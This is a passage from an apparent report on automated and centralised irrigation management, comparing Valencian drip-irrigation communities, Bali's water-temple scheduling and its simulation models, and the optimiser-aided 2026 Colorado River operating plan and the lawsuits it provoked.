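Thieves also began stealing the equipment, taking about 2,000 water meters from the Acequia Real in 2012, including 250 in one night, apparently to sell as scrap metal. Theft was worst where the drip service had not yet started, so automation can't be the main cause, though having fewer people in the fields may have made stealing easier.

### Who can read the meter

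Automation also brought in private companies, because few communities had staff who could run the new networks. In *Hybridizing the commons*, García-Mollá, Ortega-Reig and colleagues (2020) compared four communities with different degrees of company involvement. Between 2014 and 2018 they interviewed 28 farmers, as well as community officials, company staff and mayors.

In Senyera, a village with 77.5 hectares of mostly orange groves, only 55 of the community's 235 members attended the assembly that approved drip irrigation in 2004. The contract gave a local company, Tecvasa, full control of the system for ten years. Tecvasa locked the meters in metal boxes, so farmers could not compare their water use with their bills. When the board checked the bills, it found many errors, all in the company's favour. If a farmer paid late, the community had to cover the debt.

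Attendance at assemblies fell during those years, but many farmers came to the one that decided on renewal, and they voted to take back control. They kept the drip system and its automatic valves. When the automation fails, an operator opens the valves by hand, and farmers can ask him directly for an extra watering. The table gives the costs in euros per hectare per year, excluding repayment of the investment.

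| | Before drip | Drip run by Tecvasa | Drip run by the farmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the system | 180 | 572 | 468 |
| Fertiliser | Rarely above 400 | 1,680 | 541 |

The last two columns come closest to separating the effects of the technology from the effects of who controls it. Most of the increase in fertiliser costs disappeared when the company left, so the increase came mainly from the contract. But running costs stayed at more than twice their old level. Part of this is probably the cost of running any pressurised network, although Senyera's was also badly designed.

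A private company can run irrigation without such trouble. In Terrateig, 193 farmers with little tradition of managing water together hired Operagua, a much larger firm, to run almost everything. The farmers can read their own meters and leave the system without a penalty, and they question the company's staff at two assemblies a year. The community makes the final decision on cutting off water to a farmer who doesn't pay. Most farmers were satisfied, though the deputy mayor, who also farms, thought the service very expensive. In Bovens's terms, the company has to explain itself to a forum that can impose consequences.

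The river authority at first made the Acequia Real hire an outside company, but the Acequia trained its own staff and soon took over most of the work.

Voting rights protected farmers less well in Càrcer, where the board announced in 2013 that it had hired a company to manage the new network. Opponents, many of them smallholders, organised against the plan. A few days before an assembly, the board changed the proxy forms, which kept its opponents from collecting enough proxy votes. It later abandoned full privatisation under pressure, but the farmers did not replace the board until 2017.

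### Ageing farmers, subsidies and water savings

Some of these changes would probably have happened without automation. In the areas Ortega Reig studied, about 40 per cent of farmers were over 64, only 3 per cent were under 35, and about 86 per cent spent less than half their working time on farming. Such farmers have good reason to want a system that irrigates while they are elsewhere, and they may skip meetings whatever technology they use. The low turnout in Senyera in 2004 came before the drip system, so drip cannot have caused it.

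Subsidies are much of the reason conversion to drip was so fast. Public grants covered 60 per cent of the project costs on the Júcar-Túria canal, and the government agreed to pay the full cost for the Acequia Real. Managers said their main reason for converting was to save water, but only 9 per cent of farmers named that as their first reason, and half said they had converted because their association required it. Some felt deceived because they had heard that drip would be free and then had to pay for it as citrus prices fell, a hardship caused by the market and the financing rather than by central control of irrigation.

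The associations at least made the decision themselves. Ortega Reig thinks this made the change easier to accept than in Australia, where the administration installed automated canal gates directly.

Her study does not show how much water the conversion saved. Its demand figures come from the river authority's plan, which calculates them from crop needs, not from meter readings before and after. The government planned to send the water saved at the Acequia Real to farms in the province of Alicante. In Terrateig, drip irrigation and two new reservoirs roughly doubled the irrigated area without lowering the water table. The greater efficiency there allowed more farming but left no extra water in the ground.

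*Does irrigation modernization enhance drought performance?* (Hoffmann and Villamayor-Tomas, 2026) cites more evidence that water consumption rises after conversion to drip irrigation than that it falls. Less of the water that farmers apply runs off or seeps back into the aquifer, and they can use what they save to irrigate more land or grow crops that need more water.

Hoffmann and Villamayor-Tomas also asked representatives of 61 irrigation communities across Spain, at national congresses in 2018 and 2022, how satisfied members were with the way their community handled droughts. They counted a score of at least 3 out of 5 as satisfied. By that measure, members were satisfied in 21 of the 31 communities that mainly used drip or sprinklers and in 22 of the 30 that mainly used furrows or flooding, so neither technology had a clear advantage. But representatives may rate their own management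 too generously, and the survey did not record whether a computer or a farmer opened the valves.

The survey also gives some reason to doubt that modern irrigation systems reduce attendance at assemblies. In the published data, attendance rose during droughts in 21 of the 31 communities that mainly use drip or sprinklers, compared with 14 of the other 30. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, and a rise during a drought does not show how many farmers attend in an ordinary year. Drip has also reached the Huerta. Moncada, Tormos and Favara still reported none, but Benàger-Faitanar, one of the Water Tribunal's communities, reported drip or sprinklers on 60 per cent of its land.

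## Bali: a central planting schedule replaces the water temples

Rice farmers on the Indonesian island of Bali coordinated their planting for centuries through a network of temples. In the 1970s the government told them to plant new varieties as often as they could, regardless of the temple calendar. Within about a decade, pests and water shortages were ruining harvests. Officials and foreign consultants, not a computer, chose this policy. Only afterwards did an anthropologist and an ecologist use a simulation to test whether the farmers' old schedule had been better. But the planners tried to raise the rice harvest while leaving out something that the farmers knew affected it, which is a mistake an optimiser can also make.

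### Subaks and water temples

A subak is an association of farmers whose fields share one source of irrigation water. Most have fewer than a hundred members, according to Jasper's *An Island Is Thinking* (2019). The members own shares of the flow and divide it precisely, down to a pipe two fingers wide that waters a quarter of a hectare. A single fallen branch can cut off dozens of farmers, so all members watch and repair the canals. The head of the subak can fine members who break its rules, according to the SES Library, a collection of case studies at Arizona State University.

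Subaks on the same river also have to agree with one another, which they do at water temples. Lansing and Miller (2004), in *Cooperation, Games, and Ecological Feedback*, describe two neighbouring weirs on the Petanu river. The upper weir serves one subak with 100 hectares, and the lower weir serves ten subaks with 350 hectares, in two blocks that each have a temple. Both congregations belong to a larger regional temple, so the subaks are organised in the nested layers of Ostrom's eighth principle. Representatives of the ten subaks meet at the regional temple once a year to decide what everyone will plant and when.

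*Priests and programmers* (Lansing, 1991) describes one such rotation among three groups, all of which grow rice in the rainy season. In the dry season, one group is sure of water for a second rice crop, and another grows vegetables, with water every five days. The third plants rice or vegetables, depending on how much water is in the river.

Accounts differ on how much the priests decide. The teaching case *The Blind Spot in the Green Revolution* (Wei, Burnside and Che-Castaldo) says that priests set the irrigation schedules after consulting farmers. *Adaptive self-organization of Bali's ancient rice terraces* (Lansing, Thurner and colleagues, 2017) reports that farmers choose the schedules by consensus in subak meetings. Priests also mediate when subaks quarrel over water. The hardest questions go to the high priest of the temple at Lake Batur, the crater lake that Balinese farmers regard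 as the source of their water.

### Pests against water

Rice needs the most water at the start of a crop, when farmers soak the dry fields. If a whole valley plants at once, the river may not meet the demand. But insects, rats and plant diseases move between fields and survive as long as rice is growing nearby. If neighbours harvest together and leave a large enough area fallow, the pests starve. Lansing and Miller cite field data in which pests took about 1 per cent of the crop after synchronised harvests, and more than 50 per cent under continual cropping.

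They reduce the problem to a game between an upstream farmer, who has first claim on the water, and a downstream farmer. Each chooses one of two planting dates. Suppose a full harvest is 10 sacks, and the downstream farmer loses 4 sacks to water shortage if both plant on the same date. Planting on different dates avoids the shortage but lets pests travel between the fields, which reduces both harvests. The table gives the harvests in sacks, with the upstream farmer's first.

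| Pest damage to each farmer if they plant apart | They plant together | They plant apart |
|---|---|---|
| 5 sacks | 10 and 6 | 5 and 5 |
| 3 sacks | 10 and 6 | 7 and 7 |
| 1 sack | 10 and 6 | 9 and 9 |

When pests would destroy 5 sacks of rice, both farmers want to plant on the same date and only have to agree on which one. A temple that announces the date needs no power to punish, because anyone who ignores it loses rice. The pests also give the downstream farmer some leverage over her upstream neighbour, much as the brushwood dam did in Nepal, because he can't starve the pests in his field while they can feed in hers.

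When pests cost 3 sacks, the downstream farmer would rather plant on a different date from the upstream farmer, while he would rather plant on the same date as her. The game's only equilibrium is therefore for each to pick a date at random. Together they then harvest 15 sacks on average, one fewer than if they always planted at the same time. He can improve on this by sending her some of his water. If that water is worth slightly more than one sack to each of them, planting together gives him almost 9 sacks and her just over 7. She then no longer gains by switching dates, and both harvest more than they would by picking dates at random.

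Worse pests can also raise the total harvest. If the damage rises from 3 sacks to 5, she gives in and plants when he does. The total rises from 15 sacks to 16, but her own harvest falls from an average of 6.5 to 6. If the damage is 1 sack, planting at different times gives a larger total than planting together.

In 1998 researchers asked 150 farmers in ten subaks whether pests or water shortages were worse. Almost all the farmers in the middle and lower parts of a subak named water. Those in the upper part split about evenly, although in the game the upstream farmer has only pests to fear. The game's prediction fit better in comparisons between subaks. In three pairs where one subak got most of its water from the other, farmers upstream were more worried about pests and farmers downstream about water. Subak heads also agreed to synchronise more in years of heavy pest damage and less in years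 of light rain.

The game treats each subak as one player, so it does not explain why individual farmers keep to their subak's agreements. Subaks enforce these agreements with fines and social pressure. Harvests seem fairly even within subaks. In another survey, 39 of 40 farmers thought their harvest was about the same as those of others in their subak.

### Continuous cropping

Indonesia was importing rice when its government adopted the methods of the Green Revolution, the international campaign to raise yields with new crop varieties, fertilisers and pesticides. The government banned Balinese farmers from planting native rice, which matures slowly, and legally required them to grow two or three crops of the new varieties a year. By 1977 the new rice covered 70 per cent of the terraces in south-central Bali. The temples kept their ceremonies but lost control of planting. The central policy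 amounted to an order to plant continuously, so neighbouring subaks no longer had a common fallow.

In 1979 the Asian Development Bank launched the Bali Irrigation Project, a large engineering scheme with an irrigation schedule to match the faster-growing rice. *Balinese Water Temples Withstand the Tests of Time and Technology*, a page from the US National Science Foundation, puts the cost of the modernisation at $54 million.

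Harvests rose at first. According to Lansing and Miller, local farm offices then warned that irrigation timetables had broken down and pest numbers were soaring. Officials responded with one resistant rice variety after another. IR-36 reduced the damage from an insect called the brown planthopper but soon succumbed to tungro virus. Its successor, PB 50, reduced tungro but caught a fungal disease. Output fell sharply between 1982 and 1985, and in some areas pests took nearly the whole crop. Farmers remember the time as *poso*, meaning hunger and harvest failure.

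Many farmers pressed for a return to temple scheduling, even though the new rice had earned them cash. Consultants on the irrigation project attributed this to religious conservatism and recommended pesticides. Lansing, an anthropologist who had been studying the temples, told Bank officials that the rituals were part of a system for managing water and pests, but by his own account he made little impression.

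Lansing and Miller call these years a natural experiment, but it is hard to isolate the schedule's effect because the government also changed the rice, the chemicals and the number of crops, and no comparable part of the island kept the old system. The new varieties were more vulnerable to pests, and the pesticides also killed insects that eat pests, so some of the losses would probably have occurred even with a common fallow. The effectiveness of a common fallow also depends on its scale. In Java, synchronised planting controlled pests on areas of 10 to 100 hectares but did rather badly over thousands of hectares after long fallows, apparently because the pests' natural enemies recovered too late.

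By 1988 the Bank was taking the temples more seriously. Its evaluation mission interviewed leaders at the Batur temple who had helped establish some 45 new subaks in ten years. The project's own office had had "minimal success" in developing new irrigated areas, and the mission suggested that it ask the temple leaders for advice. *Old Ways Restored after 'Experts' Fail*, a 1994 Boston Globe article, reported that the Bank had "admitted its error". But in the passage that Lansing quotes from the evaluation, the mission praises the temple leaders' work with new subaks without conceding that continuous cropping caused the pest outbreaks.

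The government now supports the temples' role in pest control, and UNESCO made five of Bali's watersheds a World Heritage site in 2012. The subaks' main problem is now the loss of their land and water, partly to hotels and golf courses. Jasper reported in 2019 that about 1,000 of the remaining 80,000 hectares of subak land were disappearing each year.

### The Lansing-Kremer simulation

The National Science Foundation (1987) granted $101,983 for Lansing and the ecologist James Kremer to build a computer model of the temple system, which they published in 1993. The model calculates the harvest from a given planting schedule. It covers 172 subaks on two rivers, the Oos and the Petanu, and runs in monthly steps.

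The researchers entered the rainfall, its effect on river flow in each of 12 catchments, and the size and position of every subak. For each crop, they entered its growing time, highest possible yield and sensitivity to pests. They also entered how fast the pests multiply and how far they spread.

Each month the program compares the water at each dam with what the subaks there need. If there is too little, all of them take the same proportional cut. *Stylized Models to Analyze Robustness of Irrigation Systems* (Janssen and Anderies, 2006), which uses a rebuilt version of the program, shows how this affects the yield. If a crop grows for three months and gets all the water it needs in the first month, 90 per cent in the second and 50 per cent in the third, the average is (1 + 0.9 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.8, so the harvest is 20 per cent below the maximum. Pests then reduce it further. They multiply where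 rice is growing and move towards neighbouring fields that have fewer pests, so each subak's losses depend partly on what its neighbours have planted.

Kremer held the environmental conditions constant and varied only which subaks planted together. In one run, each subak chose its schedule at random, which resembled the years of continuous cropping. In others, all 172 planted at once, half planted a month after the rest, or subaks planted in clusters that followed the temples. Random planting yielded 4.9 tonnes of rice per hectare. The temple clusters did best, because neighbours shared a fallow while different clusters needed water at different times. According to the Boston Globe article, the temple clusters did best with both the traditional rice and the new varieties.

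To check the program, the researchers gave it the actual rainfall and each subak's actual schedule, then compared its predicted harvests with measured ones. The correlation was about 0.90 over two harvests in 1989. That is a close fit, but the correlation would be just as high if every prediction were doubled. The measured harvests also came from schedules that farmers used that year, so they are much weaker evidence about what would happen if all 172 subaks planted at once, or each at random. Predictions for those cases depend heavily on the assumptions about pests.

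It is also unclear how much the simulation changed anyone's mind. SBE Nuggets credits Lansing's work with the change in policy. But the Bank's evaluation came a year before the harvests the researchers used to check the model, and Lansing and Miller date the first official recognition of the temples to the mid-1980s and mention strong pressure from farmers. Jasper points to the Balinese scholars who worked with Lansing, including Nyoman Sutawan, and thinks the model mainly convinced the banks that they would lose money.

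### How coordination could arise

Lansing and Kremer also tested whether such clusters could form without a planner. They started every subak on a random schedule. After each simulated year, a subak compared its harvest with those of its four closest neighbours and, if any had done better, copied the schedule of the best one. Within ten years the schedules had stabilised. The average yield rose from 4.9 to 8.6 tonnes per hectare, and the clusters looked much like the real temple groups. Lansing says in a Santa Fe Institute article that in repeated runs it was "almost impossible not to grow" a water temple network.

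Janssen (2007), in *Coordination in irrigation systems*, reanalysed the model and found that this depended on how pests behaved and how subaks made decisions. His work with Anderies shows one reason. They compared subaks that copied successful neighbours with subaks that decided each month whether to plant, based on the water and pests around them. They varied the number of links along which pests could spread, and ran each version 100 times, simulating 100 years each time.

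Copying did well on the original network of 161 links. With more links, subaks that copied synchronised over too large an area and ran short of water. Janssen and Anderies concluded that copying works well only at a particular density of links and that its success in the original model "might be an artifact" of the local ecology. They added that nobody has a systematic understanding of how real subaks decide.

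These results weaken the account of how the temples arose more than they weaken the case against continuous cropping. Farmers may have settled on a good planting pattern by arguing at temple meetings, but a shared fallow would starve pests either way.

In their 2017 paper, Lansing and colleagues returned to copying with a simpler model, a grid of 100 by 100 farms with four possible schedules. A farm's harvest is

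H = 5 − a / (0.1 + p) − b × w

where p is the share of nearby farms on the same schedule and w is the share of all farms on it. The numbers a and b set the strength of pests and water stress. In one simulation a was 0.5 and b was 9.6. If a quarter of the whole grid shares a farm's schedule and so do all its neighbours, it harvests 5 − 0.45 − 2.4 = 2.15. If only a quarter of its neighbours share it, it harvests 5 − 1.43 − 2.4 = 1.17.

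When farmers copied the best of their four neighbours, average harvests came close to the maximum within ten crops, or about five years. Copying whatever most neighbours did also raised harvests quickly, but copying a neighbour at random did worse.

The model produced many small patches of farms that shared a schedule and a few very large ones, in proportions that closely matched satellite images of six rice-growing regions of Bali. But it did so only when pests and water stress were almost exactly in balance, with b about 20 times a. Lansing, Chung and Thurner later reproduced a similar pattern with a physics model in *Bali's ancient rice terraces* (2021), reasoning that farmers had had a thousand years to come close to the best arrangement. Since both models fit, the pattern can't show that farmers got there by copying.

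The anthropologist Stefan Helmreich raised a different objection in 1999, arguing that the simulation makes the temple system look like a part of nature that adapts by itself, and so hides the politics and history behind it. The copying rule doesn't allow for one subak forcing another to give way, and a yield per hectare doesn't show how a landowner and a tenant divide the crop. Historians still disagree about how much Bali's kings were involved in irrigation before the Dutch conquest. Some nineteenth-century European accounts mention kings taxing rice land and farmers digging the canals.

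### The variable the planners left out

The planners bred resistant rice and subsidised pesticides, but they did not account for the effect of the planting schedule on the number of pests. Suppose a field yields 10 sacks per crop under the old system, with two crops a year, and 12 sacks per crop of the new rice, with three crops a year. Without pests, continuous cropping yields 36 sacks a year, compared with 20 under the old system. With the losses that Lansing and Miller cite, 1 per cent for synchronised harvests and 50 per cent for continual cropping, it yields 18 sacks, compared with 19.8 under the old system.

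An optimiser with the first calculation as its objective would have chosen continuous cropping, however well it searched. Modern optimisers can weigh many objectives at once, as those for the Colorado River do, but somebody has to know which ones to include. In Bali the farmers knew and told the officials, but they had no forum that could make the consultants test the claim before dismissing it.

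Nobody used AI in Bali, so the case can't show whether a learning system would have done better. Such a system might also have missed the problem, because pest losses in records from the years of temple scheduling would have been only about 1 per cent of the crop and would have looked unimportant. But a system with monthly pest counts might have detected the damage in the first bad seasons, well before officials changed course.

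The authority of a computer model can also make objections easier to dismiss. *Remodeling Environments* (Littlejohn, Boy and colleagues, 2022) describes how Japanese officials used tsunami models to set the height of new seawalls after the 2011 disaster. The models left out the flow of water and minerals from land to sea that people farming shellfish and other sealife depended on. They also left out population, and more than half of 67 planned sites in one survey had no residents. When local people objected, officials often appealed to the models' objectivity.

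Lansing and Kremer put the missing variable into a program, and then had to decide who would use it. They demonstrated it at the Batur temple to the high priest and two officials of the irrigation project. All three found it useful but wanted the researchers to check the results with farmers and the regional irrigation offices. According to Wei and colleagues, the officials then agreed to install it in the government's irrigation offices, saying that it was too technical for farmers and that their offices controlled the dams anyway. Lansing and Kremer had hoped it would give the farmers more power.

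By 1994 a programmer from Apple was revising the program for farmers as well as for government farm advisers, as part of a United Nations project. When Lansing brought the prototype to the Umelawas subak, whose rice was suffering from viruses and insects, the farmers and officials talked with each other for three hours.

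## The Colorado River: optimised operating rules without an agreement

Officials in Bali wanted to keep Lansing and Kremer's program in government offices because they thought it too technical for farmers. By contrast, the US Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the big dams on the Colorado River, put its river model online for anyone with a web browser. It also used an optimiser to generate hundreds of possible rules for running the two main reservoirs. The seven US states on the river still could not agree on new rules, and the federal government issued its own plan in August 2026, which Nevada challenged in court three days later.

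Officials made the decision, and no program set anyone's allocation at any stage. The optimiser generated candidate rules, a simulation scored them, and a simple machine-learning method helped analysts describe the droughts in which a plan would fail.

### Who shares the river

The Colorado supplies about 40 million people and nearly 5.5 million acres of farmland in the United States and Mexico, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026). Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming make up the Upper Basin. Arizona, California and Nevada make up the Lower Basin, and in a normal year they may together use 7.5 million acre-feet from Lake Mead, the reservoir behind Hoover Dam. (An acre-foot is the water needed to cover an acre one foot deep, about 1,233 cubic metres.) Lake Powell, behind Glen Canyon Dam, feeds Lake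 Mead from upstream. The basin also has 30 federally recognised Native American tribes, and the size of some of their water rights is still unsettled.

When the states divided the river in the 1922 Colorado River Compact, they overestimated how much water it carried. Alexander (2018), in *Searching for a Robust Operation of Lake Mead*, a thesis the Bureau funded, explains that the states relied on flows from 1905 to 1922, which averaged 16.4 million acre-feet a year. Later reconstructions put the long-term average near 14.3 million. In the driest ten years on record, 2012 to 2021, the flow averaged 11.8 million.

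Guidelines from 2007 and drought plans from 2019 helped the states cope with the shortfall. Both expire in 2026, along with key agreements with Mexico. The 2007 guidelines tie cuts in water deliveries to the level of Lake Mead. When the lake falls below 1,075 feet above sea level, Arizona, Nevada and Mexico together lose 400,000 acre-feet a year. The cut rises to 500,000 below 1,050 feet and to 600,000 below 1,025 feet. These cuts were too small to stop the reservoirs from falling.

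### How the optimiser finds rules

Negotiators settled on the 2007 guidelines after working through hundreds of alternatives by hand. Alexander used Borg for this search, an evolutionary algorithm that generates new candidates from the best ones it has found so far. Each candidate, called a policy, is a complete set of rules for Lake Mead made up of 14 numbers: six lake levels that trigger cuts, the sizes of those six cuts, and two lake levels at which users may take extra water.

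Borg starts with random policies. The Bureau's river simulation then models 12 reservoirs month by month from 2017 to 2060 under each policy. Alexander ran every policy with 12 sequences of river flow from the historical record and averaged the results. The simulation scores each policy on eight objectives, and Borg keeps a policy unless another does at least as well on all eight and better on at least one. Borg then combines and alters the policies it has kept to make new candidates. It has seven ways of doing this and more often uses those that have recently produced good policies.

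Four invented policies and two objectives show how the selection works. Lower numbers are better in both columns.

| Policy | Months with Lake Mead below 1,000 feet | Average cut (million acre-feet a year) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 1.5 |
| B | 8% | 0.9 |
| C | 20% | 0.4 |
| D | 10% | 1.2 |

Borg discards policy D because B keeps the lake higher and cuts deliveries less. It keeps the other three. Moving from A to B reduces delivery cuts by 0.6 million acre-feet a year but leaves the lake low four times as often, and the search cannot show whether that trade-off is a good one.

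To choose among A, B and C, somebody has to decide how much a low lake matters compared with a cut. Suppose the negotiators treat each percentage point of low months as equal to 0.05 million acre-feet of cuts. Policy A then scores 1.6, B scores 1.3 and C scores 1.4, so B wins with the lowest score. If they count each point as 0.02 million, C wins with 0.8. If they count it as 0.2 million, A wins with 1.9. A dam operator and a farmer about to lose water would probably choose different rates.

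A search usually ends with more policies when it has more objectives. If D were the best of the four at keeping Lake Powell high, Borg would have to retain D too. With eight objectives, Alexander's search tested 7,500 policies in two weeks and ended with 751 that no other policy beat.

The Bureau later expanded the search, as RiverWare's *CRSS Modeling Enhancements to Support Long-Term Planning in the Colorado River Basin* (2023) describes. It added rules for releasing water from Lake Powell and tried about ten general approaches, such as cuts that rise in steps or along a sliding scale. For each approach, it used 8 sequences of river flow, 5 random starting points and 5,000 to 7,000 policies per starting point. After these 200,000 to 280,000 simulations, roughly 200 to 800 policies remained.

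Five of Alexander's eight objectives concerned the Lower Basin: how often Lake Mead fell below 1,000 feet, how often cuts occurred, how many years in a row they lasted, and their average and largest size. The other three measured how often Lake Powell fell too low to generate electricity, how much water it released, and how often ten-year deliveries to the Lower Basin fell below 75 million acre-feet. Several of the eight came from an earlier Bureau study. None measured which state, tribe or farm bore a cut, or how short of water Upper Basin users were. As in Bali, outcomes that nobody entered as objectives had no influence on the search.

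### Planning without probabilities

A conventional risk analysis runs a plan through many possible sequences of river flow and counts how often it fails. The failure rate depends on which sequences are used. A plan might fail in 10 per cent of those that resemble the past century and in 50 per cent of those that resemble the past 20 years. Scientists expect a drier river but don't agree on how much drier, or on how likely each possibility is, a situation planners call deep uncertainty.

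The Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) describes how the agency compared operating plans across many possible futures. The Bureau combined 400 sequences of river flow with three starting reservoir levels to produce 1,200 futures running from 2027 to 2060. It then measured each plan's robustness, the percentage of futures in which the plan meets a stated goal, such as keeping Lake Powell above 3,500 feet in every month. The percentage is useful for ranking plans, but it is not a probability of success, because nobody claims that the 1,200 futures are equally likely.

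The ranking of policies depends on the goal. Suppose policy A keeps Lake Mead above 1,000 feet every month in 90 of 100 futures, and policy C does so in 40. A is more robust by that standard. But if the goal is to keep the average cut below 1 million acre-feet, A might succeed in 20 futures and C in 95. The threshold matters too. If the lake has to stay above 1,000 feet in only nine months out of ten, C might succeed in 75 futures instead of 40 with the same rules.

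Alexander met this problem when he tested his 751 policies in 657 combinations of river flow and water demand, which took two months of computing. He first tried to measure each policy's regret, which is how far it falls short of a benchmark such as the best policy in the same future. If a policy leaves Lake Mead low in 10 per cent of months and the best one does so in 6 per cent, its regret is (10 − 6) / 10 = 0.4. He could not find a dependable version of this measure because the results changed so much with the method of combining objectives. Counting the futures in which a policy met its goals worked better, but the results still depended on which objectives he included and what minimum performance he required.

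The University of Colorado's *Establishing a Framework for Robust Planning in the Colorado River Basin* describes a follow-up project that looked for the conditions under which policies fail. The Bureau did the same for its own plans with a machine-learning algorithm called the Patient Rule Induction Method. The algorithm takes one measure of river flow, such as the average over the driest ten years, and finds the value that separates the futures where a plan succeeds from those where it fails. The Bureau set this value so that about 90 per cent of the futures on the safe side met the goal.

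Under one plan, the Supply Driven Alternative, Lake Powell would probably fall below 3,500 feet if the river's flow averaged less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year over ten years. The average from 2012 to 2021 was 11.8 million, so the plan would probably fail if that decade's flows were repeated. People who disagree about the climate can still use this result, because it doesn't depend on how likely such a drought is.

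The Bureau set the goals for water deliveries and river flow itself. For subjects such as fish and air quality, it worked with outside specialists from May 2024, in three to six meetings per subject. Its incomplete list of participants includes federal agencies, a federal research centre and consulting firms, but no state or tribe.

### The public Web Tool

People outside the government could set their own goals in the Post-2026 Operations Exploration Web Tool, which the Bureau of Reclamation developed with the University of Colorado and the company Virga Labs. The Bureau's *Description of Alternatives* (2026) gives the period of public access as December 2023 to March 2026, though the agency elsewhere gives November 2023 as the launch date.

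Anyone with a browser and a login could use the Bureau of Reclamation's web tool. Users could choose among 48 combinations of approaches to Lake Powell releases and Lower Basin deliveries, then set the trigger levels and volumes. The tool ran each strategy through the Bureau's river model and compared it with hundreds of others. According to the Bureau's *Post-2026 Operations Exploration Web Tool*, the tool covered more than 8,000 combinations of river flow, demand and starting conditions. Staff offered to help anyone who got stuck or wanted a strategy that the tool could not build. The Bureau had also given six training webinars in 2023, which tribes, states, irrigation districts, campaign groups and Mexico attended.

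By November 2025, 791 people had registered and created 356 strategies of their own. The Bureau's final count was more than 500, which may include some that its own staff loaded. The tool hid who had made each strategy. This let a state's engineers try out a concession without their rivals learning of it, but it also meant that no strategy was binding on anyone.

The Bureau says that insights from the strategies informed its alternatives. It credits the tool with a major role in the Maximum Operational Flexibility Alternative, and the National Park Service and the Fish and Wildlife Service used it to set goals for the Enhanced Coordination Alternative, but the Bureau chose neither. The Bureau did not treat use of the tool as formal input, so people who wanted their views on the record had to submit comments on the draft plans by 2 March 2026.

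The tool also left out how to divide the cuts, which mattered greatly to the states. In the 2023 version, a user could set only the total cut for the Lower Basin. Suppose two cities each have a right to 100 units of water, and the total cut is 60. A priority system takes all 60 from the city with the newer right, while a proportional system takes 30 from each. Lake Mead ends up at the same level either way, so a program that scores only reservoir levels and total cuts gives both systems the same score.

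### From failed talks to a federal plan

The Upper and Lower Basin states submitted separate proposals in March 2024 and revised them that winter. The Bureau modelled both and concluded that neither was a suitable basis for running the two reservoirs together. In the spring and summer of 2025, all seven states considered the idea behind the Supply Driven Alternative but did not fully agree on it. After the Bureau published its draft in January 2026, the talks moved on to other ideas. It is unclear whether the plan's weakness in a repeat of the last drought contributed to that shift.

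In July 2026 the Bureau published its final environmental impact statement, the formal study that precedes a federal decision. Its preferred plan had not been in the draft, and the Web Tool had closed four months earlier. The table compares this plan with three of the others. The cuts shown are the largest in any year under each plan and include an assumed share for Mexico.

| Plan | Largest cut (million acre-feet) | How users divide it | What the Upper Basin contributes |
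|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0.6 | By priority | Nothing specified |
| Basic Coordination | 1.48 | By priority | Possible extra measures to protect Glen Canyon Dam |
| Enhanced Coordination | 3.0 | In proportion | Conservation of up to 200,000 acre-feet a year, later 350,000 |
| Preferred plan | 3.6 | By priority, unless users agree otherwise | Voluntary, up to 200,000 acre-feet a year |

The preferred plan allows cuts of up to 3 million acre-feet a year in Arizona, California and Nevada, not counting Mexico's share. That is 40 per cent of what the three states may use in a normal year. The plan is a framework for making rules until 2036, and the government expects to issue the rules themselves in guidelines every two years. The Bureau originally wanted rules for about 20 years, assuming the states would agree. If they agree later, the framework gives their recommendations priority; otherwise,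 the Secretary of the Interior decides.

The secretary, Doug Burgum, signed the decision and the first guidelines on 21 August. The two reservoirs together held less water than at any time since Lake Powell began to fill in 1963, according to the Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026). For 2027 and 2028, the three Lower Basin states must cut their use by 1.25 million acre-feet a year, and more if conditions worsen, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Federal officials announce water cuts as Colorado River supplies continue to plunge* (2026). Arizona bears about 60 per cent of that. It must cut 760,000 acre-feet, roughly 27 per cent of its supply, as ABC15's *Arizona's Colorado River water cuts to increase by 48%* (2026) reports.

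### Nevada's lawsuit

Nevada has a right to only 300,000 acre-feet a year, and the decision could cut this by up to 213,556, or 71 per cent, according to *Nevada sues Interior over cuts to 'already meager' Colorado River water allocation* (Heath, 2026). *Nevada sues over Colorado River plans, aiming to protect Las Vegas* (Corona, 2026) reports that experts regard this worst case as Nevada's own interpretation of the plan, and it could arise only if the reservoirs keep falling. But the Las Vegas area, which has two-thirds of the state's population, had already cut its water use per person by 58 per cent in about 20 years, so it has fewer easy savings left.

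Nevada argues that the federal government misread the law and failed to consider important alternatives to such deep cuts, and has asked a federal judge to block the framework. *Arizona Joins Nevada's Lawsuit Challenging Federal Colorado River Plan* (Casanova, 2026) reports that Arizona applied to join the case on 16 October. The Central Arizona Project, which carries river water to Arizona's most populated areas, applied later that month. On 6 November, *Federal government seeks more time to respond to Arizona's Colorado River lawsuit* (Klepp, 2026) reported that the government had asked for more time to reply.

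Unlike the Web Tool, the lawsuit gives the states a forum in Bovens's sense, a court that can make the Bureau justify its decision and can impose consequences. But courts are slow and expensive, whereas Ostrom's design principles call for quick, cheap hearings. Experts interviewed in *Everyone loses if the Colorado River compact heads to Supreme Court* (Thakore, 2026) feared that litigation would be costly and unproductive.

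### What the states and tribes want

The Lower Basin states object that only they face mandatory cuts. The Central Arizona Project also argues that the decision violates the 1922 compact and allows an existing breach to continue (Edwards, 2026, *Colorado River water fight escalates as Arizona heavyweight to join Trump lawsuit*). The new framework allows annual releases from Lake Powell as low as 5 million acre-feet. Ten such years would deliver 50 million, well below the 75 million that Alexander used as the compact's ten-year benchmark. Releases need not stay that low for ten years, but the possibility explains why downstream users are worried.

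Upper Basin leaders reply that their states "strictly regulate water use" and already impose mandatory reductions when supplies are short. On this view, a plan that counts only new federal cuts leaves out losses that upstream farmers have borne for years. The Colorado dispute is harder than that of the two farmers sharing a pond, where the upstream farmer could take his full share however little was left, because the two basins disagree about who has felt the shortage. Measuring both basins' cuts in the same way would help test their claims, though it would not settle what the compact requires.

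The tribes' complaint is mainly about who takes part in the negotiations. *Tribes along the Colorado River are still fighting for their rights* (Romo-Buenrostro, 2026) reports that they have legal and cultural claims to the river but no formal seat in the negotiations. Arizona's largest and most senior holder of water rights said the government had left it out of the final discussions (Krol, 2026, *Colorado River tribes say feds left them out of final shortage talks*). When the decision came out, tribes said they had not received proper consideration (Herrera Carbajal, 2026, *Tribes push back on federal plan for Colorado River water cuts*).

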